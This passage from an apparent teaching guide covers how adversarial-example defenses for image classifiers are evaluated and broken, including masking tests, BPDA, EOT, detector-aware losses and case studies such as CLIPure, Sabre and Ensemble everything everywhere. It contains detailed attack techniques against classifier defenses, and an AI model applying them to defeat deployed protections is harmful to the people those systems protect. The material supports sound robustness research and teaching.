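At least some of this work probably began as a student project. In 2021, Pintor co-supervised Giovanni Manca's master's thesis at the University of Cagliari, *Understanding Failures of Gradient-based Attacks on Machine Learning*. Manca also co-authored the paper's 2021 preprint, but not the version published in 2022.

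### Attacking a deliberately weakened copy

All the tests so far look for symptoms. Carlini and colleagues had also suggested trying new attacks on models that somebody had broken on purpose, and Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed this into a standard procedure. They make a copy of the defense that certainly has an adversarial example for each picture, and check whether the attack can find one. For a picture x and a budget ε, the test works like this:

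1. Create random variations of x. Some lie well inside the budget, and others lie exactly at its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network except for its last layer, and save the results.
3. Train a new last layer that gives x and the inner variations one label and the edge variations another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x.

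Every edge variation is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label from x. The layers that might mask gradients are unchanged. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack takes steps. If random changes do nearly as well, the test is too easy and a pass means little.

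Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. The original attacks on eleven of them failed the test. Nobody had yet broken two of these eleven defenses, so the test results for those two were new predictions. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had left batch normalization in training mode, one of the common bugs described earlier. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

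The other unbroken defense was a detector, which needs two versions of the test. The attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector accepts in the regular version, and one that it rejects in the inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

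Two flawed attacks passed. One moved each picture away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the right label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because its new classifier is always right about the original picture. The other passed because the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks also failed the test even though they had broken their defenses. A low score therefore means that a stronger attack probably exists, but it is weak evidence of how much damage the current one can do.

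This may be the most useful test for a course, because students know that there is something to find and so can't blame a failed attack on a robust defense. It takes some work to set up, and defenses that don't end in an ordinary linear layer need their own version.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also plant weak points, but before training and for a different purpose. They give a few training pictures a wrong label, train the defended network, and then look for small changes that bring back the right label. With 1% of the pictures relabeled, they found such changes for 91.10% of the relabeled pictures that the adversarially trained network had learned with the wrong label. An ordinary targeted attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal pictures. The experiment shows that average robustness can hide very fragile cases. It doesn't test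 for masking, because a suitable change isn't guaranteed to exist.

### What a clean set of results leaves open

A defense can pass every test and still be easy to break. Athalye and colleagues say their warning signs may not cover all cases of masking, and Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy their whole checklist. Even when the tests show that gradients carry information and that an attack finds planted adversarial examples, the attack may still fail because the real ones are harder to find or because it is maximizing the wrong loss.

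*Auto-ART* (2026), a review with a testing tool, finds no single method for detecting masked gradients that covers ordinary, randomized and multimodal models as well as AI agents. In one of two newer problems it describes, researchers cleaned images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and the attack code computed incorrect gradients through it. The defense looked robust partly because of this error, which better attack code can fix.

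The other concerns TRADES, the form of adversarial training suggested earlier as a control. With some training settings, it can mask gradients and appear more robust than it is. Teachers therefore have good reason to use the released weights, which many people have attacked, and to run the masking tests on any version they train from scratch.

A defense that fails a test for masked gradients may still be partly robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training masked its gradients but kept 30% accuracy under a stronger attack. The student has to build the stronger attack to measure how much robustness is left.

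## Designing an attack for a particular defense

Earlier papers that broke defenses had usually shown only the final attack, not how the researchers found it or what else they had tried. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry wrote up their attacks on thirteen defenses partly to fill this gap and teach others the method. Every tool they used already existed, and the hard part was choosing the right one and aiming it at the right part of the defense.

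### A working method

Their procedure comes down to five steps that a student can follow:

1. Read the paper and then the code, and write down everything that happens to a picture before a label comes out.
2. State in one sentence why the defense might work, and in another why it might only appear to.
3. Find the component that the claimed robustness depends on.
4. Write the simplest loss that measures whether an attack has succeeded, and run PGD on it through the whole defense.
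5. If the attack fails, find out why, change one thing and run it again.

Reading the code matters because a defense is often simpler than the theory behind it. One of the thirteen defenses trains a network with a new loss, justified by many pages of proofs, but the network classifies a picture just by turning it into a list of numbers and picking the nearest of ten fixed target lists, one for each label. Standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss left it with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the picture to move its list toward each wrong target in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

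Complicated defenses often depend on one or two of their parts. Another of the thirteen defenses combines three networks, random draws, a detector and a four-term score for each label. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms for right and wrong labels and found that only one varied much. An attack on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, before they had tried to evade the detector.

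Sometimes the part of a defense that makes attacks fail is an accident of its code. A defense built from many small classifiers had a reported accuracy of 57%, but its code took logarithms and exponentials in an order that made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unneeded operations and used a loss on the raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then brought it below 5% by targeting each wrong label and restarting the attack five times.

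Changing one thing at a time shows which change helped. An ensemble trained to make its networks disagree had a published accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. More steps didn't help, but running the attack three times on each picture reduced accuracy to 7%. Switching to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and works back toward the original reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%. A student who made all these changes at once would have reached 0% too, but wouldn't have learned that the original attack failed mostly because its steps were too few and too small.

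### BPDA: gradients through a step that has none

Many defenses pass the picture x through a filter g before the classifier f, so the label depends on f(g(x)). If the filter rounds or compresses the picture, its slope is zero or undefined almost everywhere, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for this problem. A program normally computes the loss in a forward pass, then computes the gradient in a backward pass by multiplying the slopes of all the steps from the loss back to the pixels. BPDA runs the real filter on the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth substitute on the backward pass.

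Suppose the picture is a single number x, the filter rounds it to the nearest 0.1, and the loss is 3z, where z is the rounded value. At x = 0.43, z is 0.4 and the loss is 1.2. A tiny change in x leaves z at 0.4, so the true gradient is 0. If we treat the filter as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1, the estimated gradient is 3 × 1 = 3, so PGD raises x. A step of 0.05 takes x to 0.48, which rounds to 0.5 and raises the loss to 1.5.

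The estimated gradient is wrong at every point, since the loss is flat except where it jumps, as it does by 0.3 at x = 0.45. But it matches the average slope, because the loss rises by 3 per unit over a range that contains many jumps. With a step size of 0.01, the first step would reach 0.44 and the loss wouldn't change. The estimated gradient would still be 3, so the next few steps would carry x past the jump. This is why BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

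The substitute belongs only on the backward pass. A student who also removes the filter from the forward pass is attacking a different classifier. At x = 0.44, the program then computes a loss of 1.32, while the defended classifier's loss is still 1.2. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

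BPDA takes very little code. In the attack library described in *advertorch v0.1* (2019), `BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)` returns a version of the defense with the same output but the gradient of the identity function. In plain PyTorch, `z = x + (g(x) - x).detach()` does the same for a defense `g`. Here `z` equals `g(x)`, but PyTorch treats the bracketed term as a constant and passes the gradient to `x` unchanged.

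Some filters need a different substitute. In thermometer encoding, the value for level k of l is 1 if the brightness exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. Athalye and colleagues replaced each value with a ramp: the brightness minus k/l, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Rounding the ramp up gives the real code. (Their paper has a slip here that could confuse a student, since it rounds the ramp down, which would give almost nothing but zeros.)

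BPDA with the identity works only if the filter's output stays close to its input. If the filter turned each picture into its negative, the right slope would be −1, and with the identity every step would go the wrong way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several cleaning methods on unaltered pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so the identity works fairly well. Diffusion models partly redraw the picture, which changes even clean inputs so much that the identity works far less well.

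An attacker can train a network to imitate the filter and use that network's gradients, but this may take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* reports one such attempt on a diffusion defense, which took about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time, mostly to create training examples, and produced no useful gradients. A later attack on diffusion defenses succeeded but used two data-center graphics cards for two days. Most courses should leave these defenses to final projects.

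Students should also check whether they need BPDA. Every step has a gradient in the defense that cleans digit images with a Fourier transform, mentioned earlier for its claim about 55 rewritten pixels. Tramèr and colleagues only had to rewrite it in a library that computes gradients automatically. An existing attack then fooled it by changing about 15 pixels, as many as the attack needs against an undefended classifier.

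### EOT: gradients through random choices

If a defense makes random choices, each run gives a different gradient. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over those choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker therefore runs the defense n times on the same picture at each step and averages the gradients.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker should raise this pixel, but a single run gives the right sign only about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs keeps the mean at 0.1 and reduces the standard deviation to 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is then one standard deviation above zero, so the sign is right about 84% of the time.

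If every pixel behaves this way, a step based on one run raises the loss by only about 8% as much as a perfect step, because 54% of the pixels move the right way and 46% move the wrong way. With 100 runs, the figure is about 68%. Getting 98% of the signs right takes about 400 runs, so beyond some point the computing time is better used for more steps. Many small steps also average out some of the noise, since wrong moves partly cancel.

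EOT can break a randomized defense by sampling its random choices, without covering all of them. One defense enlarges a picture to a random size, up to 330 pixels wide, and places it at random in a 331 by 331 pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its authors tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking many more was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at every step of their attack. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted the attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

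Restarts can't replace this averaging, because each restart still follows noisy gradients. ME-Net, the defense that deletes random pixels, was originally tested against BPDA with several restarts but without EOT. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained version. To find out what was still protecting the weaker model, they tried a better approximation of the filter, which didn't help. They also removed the filter and attacked the classifier alone, but still couldn't get accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures seems to have made the classifier itself slightly robust, so 15% was probably close to the lowest accuracy an attack could reach.

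### Choosing a loss when there is a detector

When a defense includes a detector, the attacker has to fool the classifier and get the detector to accept the picture. Adding a loss for the classifier to a loss for the detector often fails, partly because PGD's sign step uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel. Suppose that at one pixel the classifier's loss has a gradient of +0.5 and the detector's has −0.1. The sum is +0.4, so PGD raises the pixel by a full step, exactly as it would if there were no detector. Wherever the two gradients have opposite signs, the larger one sets the direction of the step. Multiplying the detector's loss by 10 would make PGD lower this pixel instead, but the right weight may differ between pictures and change during the attack.

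More terms make this worse. The detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* accepts a picture only if noise hardly changes the classifier's output and an attack can change the label in a few steps. Clean pictures usually pass both tests. The paper's own adaptive attack combined four terms with almost no weighting between them. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term, which serves only to fool the classifier, outweighed the others.

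Their own attack used ordinary PGD, with no combined loss, until the classifier was confidently wrong. They then searched along the straight line between the resulting image and the original. If a point's predicted label withstood noise but was too hard to change, they moved closer to the original, and if noise changed the label too easily, they moved back. The right point was sometimes less than a ten-thousandth of the way along the line from the original, so they halved the search range at each step instead of trying evenly spaced points. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the attack images.

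Feature matching can get past several components at once. The attacker picks a clean picture from another class, records the numbers that the network computes for it at some inner layer, and changes the attacked picture until its own numbers are as close as possible. If φ(x) stands for those numbers, x′ for the altered picture and t for the clean one, the loss to minimize is the squared distance

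‖φ(x′) − φ(t)‖²

Everything that the defense later computes from φ is then nearly the same as for the clean picture. The classifier gives the altered picture the clean picture's label, and a detector that accepts the clean picture will usually accept the altered one too. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to defeat the defense that has three networks and a four-part score. After spending some time on more complicated attacks, they found that matching an early set of features on CIFAR-10 fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

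Feature matching is not guaranteed to fool a detector that also examines the raw pixels or runs the network on other versions of the image. It is also much harder on adversarially trained networks, because a small perturbation doesn't change their activations much.

A higher loss should always mean that the attack is closer to success, a property Tramèr and colleagues call consistency. A student can test for it by asking whether the highest possible loss would guarantee a successful attack. One defense, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, has a separate detector for each label and checks only the one for the predicted label. The original evaluation used an attack designed to raise the scores of every wrong label's detector, which wasted much of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then raised only that label's detector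 score. Repeating this for every wrong label and keeping the best result reduced the defense's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

### Three worked cases

The following defenses failed for different reasons. All the results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Claimed | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% accuracy | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
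| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected, classifier always fooled |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% (42.5% without the defense) |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer, so a tiny change to the picture can switch one of two nearly equal values on and the other off, which makes the scores jump. These jumps are meant to make gradients useless. The k-Winners-Take-All paper argues that the best remaining attack is to transfer adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, but such examples often fail to transfer because two copies can differ a lot internally. The paper didn't test attacks that query the defended model directly, and its gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps without restarts.

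Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped around and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the loss along a random line from a clean image, changing the image by at most 0.1%, and saw a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the plateau where it is computed, so they needed the slope over a much wider area. To estimate it at each step, they drew 10,000 random changes about as large as the perturbation budget, applied each change and its opposite, and averaged the results. This attack broke both versions of the defense in 100 steps.

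The paper describes the averaging in two ways. The printed formula averages gradients, while the text describes finite differences, which estimate the slope from changes in the loss. Finite differences are probably the safer choice for a student rebuilding this attack. The rounding filter's gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so an average of 20,000 gradients is also 0. But the loss is 1.5 at x = 0.48 and 1.2 at x = 0.38, and dividing the difference of 0.3 by the distance of 0.1 gives a useful slope of 3.

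The Odds are Odd assumes that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than clean pictures. Its detector measures the gap between the raw score of the predicted label and that of each other label, and rejects the picture if adding noise shrinks any of these gaps too much on average. The invented numbers below show how different attacks affect one such gap. In this example, the detector rejects any picture whose gap shrinks by more than 3.

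| Picture | Gap without noise | Average gap with noise | Shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0.1 | −8 | 8.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 35 | 5 |

PGD makes the classifier far more confident than it is about clean pictures, so the gap has a lot of room to shrink. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily switches the label back. The defense's original evaluation included an adaptive attack, PGD with EOT. It made the examples more resistant to noise, but its loss still rewarded extreme confidence, so the detector caught most of them.

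A successful example has to look ordinary in both respects. Tramèr and colleagues made the example's raw scores match those of a clean picture from another class, which is feature matching at the network's last layer. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. The ten-source version caught fewer because each of its tests has to be less strict to avoid rejecting too many clean pictures. They then applied EOT to the matching loss, so that the scores also matched under noise, and detection fell to 0%. EOT had done little in the original evaluation because it was combined with the wrong loss.

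In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, Mixup Inference makes 15 blends of the input with other pictures and averages the scores. Each blend is 60% input and 40% a random picture with a different predicted label. Blending reduces an attacker's change of 8/255 to 4.8/255, and its designers also hoped that adversarial changes would stop working on a picture so different from the original. They applied the defense to a network that was already adversarially trained.

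Their adaptive attack averaged finished adversarial examples. Suppose one run of PGD raises a pixel by 8/255 and another lowers it by 8/255. The average leaves the pixel unchanged and its perturbation budget unused. Each run had also followed poor gradients, and averaging several failed examples rarely produces a successful one. The attack left about 57% accuracy, not far below the 63.4% left by an attack that ignored the defense. An adaptive attack should usually reduce accuracy much further.

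Tramèr and colleagues fixed the attack by including the blending in it. At each of 50 PGD steps, they drew new pictures to blend with, computed the averaged scores as the defense does, and took the gradient through the whole calculation. This left 43.9% accuracy, so the blending added at most 1.4 points to the network's own robustness. They skipped restarts and extra steps to save computing time, and a longer attack might remove even that advantage.

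### Why no single attack suited all thirteen

None of these three attacks would have worked in the other two cases. Averaging over a wide area doesn't get past a detector that looks for unusual confidence. Trying to match a clean picture's scores doesn't help if the gradients are too erratic to follow. Taking the gradient through the blending step works only because that step has useful gradients. One of the thirteen defenses protects speech recognition, where the attacker has to make the program transcribe a full recording and its first part consistently.

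Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, if everyone used BPDA with the identity, a defender could defeat it by adding a filter that differs greatly from the identity. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask readers not to copy their attacks as templates. Standard attack suites have the same weakness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports a defense that keeps 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but 29.52% under an attack designed for it.

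Recent attacks can be just as specific. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) examines a defense that distorts the scores black-box attackers receive. As the attacker gets closer to fooling the classifier, the reported loss sometimes moves in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one. Fu and colleagues switched between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever progress stopped, and accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Switching this way would not help against a classifier that reports undistorted scores.

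An attack designed for a particular defense can be simple. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original defense papers. Against an ensemble that decides by majority vote, they first attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, knowing that this didn't quite match the vote. This reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they stopped there. Each extra part of an attack can introduce a mistake, and it is much easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

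### A recent case: CLIPure

One missing setting can still produce a record result. The CLIP model measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can classify pictures by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) cleans the picture's embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP compares with the text. It has two versions. CLIPure-Cos pushes the embedding toward that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." in ten steps, and CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model to make the embedding more typical. The paper reported 91.1% accuracy for CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier defense.

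Each cleaning step follows a gradient, so an attacker has to take the gradient of a gradient. PyTorch allows this only if the program sets `create_graph=True`, and the evaluation code left it at its default, `False`. Suppose one cleaning step computes z₁ = z₀ + 30 × h(z₀), where h is the gradient that the defense follows and 30 is the step size in CLIPure-Cos. If h falls by 0.1 for every unit that z₀ rises, the true slope of z₁ is 1 − 30 × 0.1 = −2. With the setting off, PyTorch treats h(z₀) as a constant and returns a slope of 1, so the attack pushes z₀ in the wrong direction.

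Zhang and colleagues explain the mistake in an appendix. They retested CLIPure-Cos with Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, and report 3.32% accuracy in the text and 3.71% in a table. Plain CLIP kept 4.10%, so the defense had added no robustness. They also found that it hadn't harmed clean accuracy because CLIP uses only the embedding's direction, which barely changes during cleaning. Each step is large and perpendicular to the embedding, and after ten steps the embedding points almost the same way as at the start. A student who compared the embeddings before and after cleaning would have noticed this in minutes.

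CLIPure-Diff is the more instructive version because it kept 74.61% accuracy under Square Attack, which could easily pass for real robustness, but only 0.1% under BPDA with the identity. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) corrected the gradient itself and reran AutoAttack, which reduced both versions to 0.0%. They propose a rival defense, but their result agrees with the correction by Zhang and colleagues. They also point out that EOT can't fix this mistake, since averaging many incomplete gradients gives another incomplete gradient.

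CLIPure would make a good exercise for students who have finished a simpler defense. The fix is only one line, but they have to realize that the line is missing. They also have to decide which of the paper's figures to believe, because one table still lists CLIPure-Diff at 94.6% under BPDA and EOT, and the appendix summary still describes that version as extremely robust.

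## Two breaks from start to finish

CLIPure looked robust because its evaluation code left out part of the gradient. Sabre, another defense, had a similar mistake that readers could have suspected from the paper alone.

### Sabre: one line of code, three times

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed filtering a picture's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns) and reconstructing the picture before classifying it. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences. Carlini (2024) re-evaluated the defense in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* and described the experience in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The post doesn't name the defense, but it describes the same breaks as Carlini's paper, and Carlini published both on 6 May 2024.

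One figure in the Sabre paper shows over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5. That is impossible, because the gray-square attack from the PGD checks reduces any classifier to about 10% accuracy at this budget. In another result, the defense is 83% accurate on clean pictures and 94% accurate under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that the defense removes noise from its inputs, which makes it more accurate. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the pictures unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

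The two numbers show that the attacks missed adversarial examples that must exist, but not why, so the next place to look is the code that computes the gradient.

The first look at the code showed that Sabre's evaluation wrapped the whole filter in BPDA, which is meant for filters without a useful gradient. Sabre's filter had a useful gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a worse one.

A made-up filter shows how much this can harm the attack. Suppose the filter replaces two neighboring pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, with their average, so both become 0.5. The loss is 3 times the first filtered pixel minus 2 times the second, which is 0.5. If BPDA treats the filter as the identity, the gradient is +3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives 0.7 and 0.3. Their average is still 0.5, so the loss doesn't change. The true gradient is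 +0.5 for both pixels, because each contributes half of both outputs. Raising both by 0.1 increases the average to 0.6 and the loss to 0.6. With the wrong gradient, the attack uses its whole budget on fine detail that the filter erases.

In the first break, Carlini deleted the wrapper, a one-line edit, and left the rest of the original attack unchanged. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

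Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they sent a new version. It contained a component that the paper doesn't mention, which rounds values to a precision that depends on ε, the attacker's budget. It rounds every value to 0 or 1 when ε is 0.3, the usual budget for digits, and to the nearest tenth when ε is 8/255. The defender therefore has to know ε in advance.

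Rounding does need BPDA, but this time the evaluation didn't use it. Carlini again edited one line, adding a wrapper around the rounding step, and broke the defense a second time.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the paper should have described the rounding. Diallo and Patras said it wasn't fundamental to the method and they had left it out for lack of space. Carlini argued that if the defense fails without the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if the rounding isn't necessary, the first break stands. His argument seems right, although his account is the main public record of the exchange.

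Diallo and Patras then said that the defense needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got neither code nor a description. The third version of the code, with about 300 lines changed, arrived in late May, after the blog post had appeared. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again.

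A student in this position should record which version of the defense each result applies to. The first break is enough to show that the released code is not robust, and a defense with a new component is a new target. If the student had to break every revision, the assignment could go on for as long as the defenders keep making changes.

### Ensemble everything everywhere: the claim

The second case is harder because the defense had better evidence and the attackers made a serious mistake of their own. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) aimed to build a classifier that resists attacks without adversarial training. They also presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on adversarial machine learning.

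Their defense classifies a picture like this:

1. Make four copies of the picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarge the small ones again.
2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and color.
3. Stack the copies and feed them to one network, which has learned to classify all four together.
4. Ask many of the network's layers for a label, using a small classifier attached to each.
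5. Combine their answers with a rule called CrossMax.

The fourth step is based on the observation that when an attack made the network's last layer represent a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still represented it as a dog. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on late ones. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be much harder.

CrossMax is meant to stop a single fooled layer from deciding the result. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each label, it subtracts the highest score across layers from all of that label's scores and takes the third-highest result. The strongest version combines three of these networks.

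Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with the version of AutoAttack made for randomized models. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, comparable to the three best models on the RobustBench leaderboard, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, five points above the leaderboard's best. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 pictures, so its sampling error is about four points. They also found that attacks on the model changed pictures in ways people could interpret, making them start to resemble the target class. They argued that a model with this property will usually be robust.

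### Signs of masking

A student has good reason to be suspicious before running anything. The defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both figures), at least three times the attacker's budget of 0.031, so single gradients are likely to be unreliable.

The paper's own results show how much the randomness matters. In every row, the headline figure is higher than the accuracy listed after each of two attacks from the suite, run in sequence.

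| Version without adversarial training | Accuracy after both attacks | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network trained from scratch | 44.53% | 64.06% |
| CIFAR-10, one large network | 43.75% | 53.12% |
| CIFAR-10, three large networks | 68.75% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-100, three large networks | 37.32% | 48.16% |

The headline figure probably comes from running the attacked pictures through the classifier again with new random draws. Some that fooled it the first time no longer did. Counting only pictures that fool the classifier again is fair, and other researchers have been even stricter. But a gap of almost 20 points means many of the attack's successes depended on luck, so it probably wasn't finding changes that work on average across random draws.

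CrossMax causes a separate problem. If we ignore its two subtractions and five layers give the label "truck" scores of 0, −1, −3, −4 and −6, the third-highest score is −3, so the gradient contains only information about how to raise that layer's score. If the attack raises it to −0.5, the third-highest score becomes −1 and the next gradient comes from a different layer. This switching can continue throughout the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and compare it to a game of cat and mouse.

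They also tried removing or reordering the two subtractions, using ten ordinary networks and a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 22% with the subtractions in the right order, 0% in the reverse order and 4% with neither. From this and a similar test on the full defense, they concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. The results show that the order matters, but they don't settle the question, because both real robustness and masking could depend on the order. A better test would be to attack the same networks through a smoother rule and then try the resulting pictures on CrossMax.

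### The attack, and the attackers' mistake

In November 2024, three months after the defense appeared, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published a re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They attributed the gradient masking to the defense's randomness and how it combined predictions, and used standard adaptive techniques against both.

EOT is the standard technique for handling the randomness. For CrossMax, a student could take the gradient of the layers' average score, so that every layer contributes to every step. Tramèr and colleagues did much the same with the majority-vote ensemble.

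Zhang and the others also ran PGD in up to 20 rounds to refine the changes. Their first result was a robust accuracy near zero.

Fort tried to reproduce this with new code that tracked the size of every change, but got different results. Fort (2025) explains why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each round of PGD correctly stayed within 8/255 of its starting picture, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output and measured the budget from there, so the changes accumulated.

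| Round | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | up to 160/255 |

This is the projection bug from the list of common mistakes, but in a place where it is harder to see. The PGD function was correct, so a test of that function alone would have passed. A test would catch the bug only if it compared the final picture with the original test picture. Looking at a few of the pictures would also have helped. In one that Fort shows, some pixels had changed by 83/255 and the noise was obvious.

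Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. They then corrected the attack. The new results are much weaker than the first but still contradict the original claim.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed for the strongest version without adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Starting point of the re-evaluation | 62% | 48% |
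| First re-evaluation, over budget | near 0% | near 0% |
| Corrected re-evaluation | 11% | 14% |

The fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is between 62% and 11%. According to Fort, the attackers used a simpler demonstration version of the defense, which may explain why they didn't start from 72%.

### How much robustness was left

An undefended classifier's accuracy falls to about 0% under these attacks, so 11% probably reflects a little real robustness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues keeps far more, 44%, under AutoAttack. Fort ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of the network, and measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result Fort calls preliminary. It doesn't conflict with the 14%, since the models differ, and a better attack could lower either figure.

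Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. In one picture, a change within the budget made the model label a house as a road, and in another it made the model label the sea as a mountain. Fort showed both changed pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly agreed with the model's labels. If a change alters what people see, the picture isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, and the budget is too large for that picture.

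Two selected pictures and a short list of labels can't show how often this happens. A class could find out by mixing a hundred successful attack pictures with clean ones and asking classmates who haven't seen them to label both. If people still label most of the attacked pictures correctly, the low accuracy is due to the model's errors.

Jabary, whose thesis was discussed earlier, experimented with the same defense and found that combining layers showed promise, but that "zero-cost robustness" had not been achieved without adversarial training. This fits the corrected results.

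### Where the time goes

Both accounts leave out most of the work. Carlini usually writes a short paper after breaking a defense, and has said these papers aren't very useful for teaching. In 2020, Carlini recorded one break from the first look at the code to the final result, and added a commentary a few days later.

The target was the honeypot defense from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019). It trains the network to misclassify any picture that contains certain small patterns. An ordinary attack tends to find these shortcuts, so its pictures activate the network much like the patterns do. The detector compares each picture's activity inside the network with a stored signature of the patterns and rejects close matches.

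The results use AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually rates adversarial pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks.

The timestamps in Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, show how the session went.

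| Minutes | Work | AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–26 | Set up the code | |
| 26–44 | Write ordinary PGD | |
| 44–59 | Confirm that it gives the result in the defense's paper | As published |
| 59–74 | Tune the attack, adjust the loss and check the result on a clean copy of the defense | 0.40 |
| 74–125 | Split the attack into two modes | 0.25 |
| 125–142 | Adjust settings, try ideas that don't help, run the attack for longer | 0.017 |

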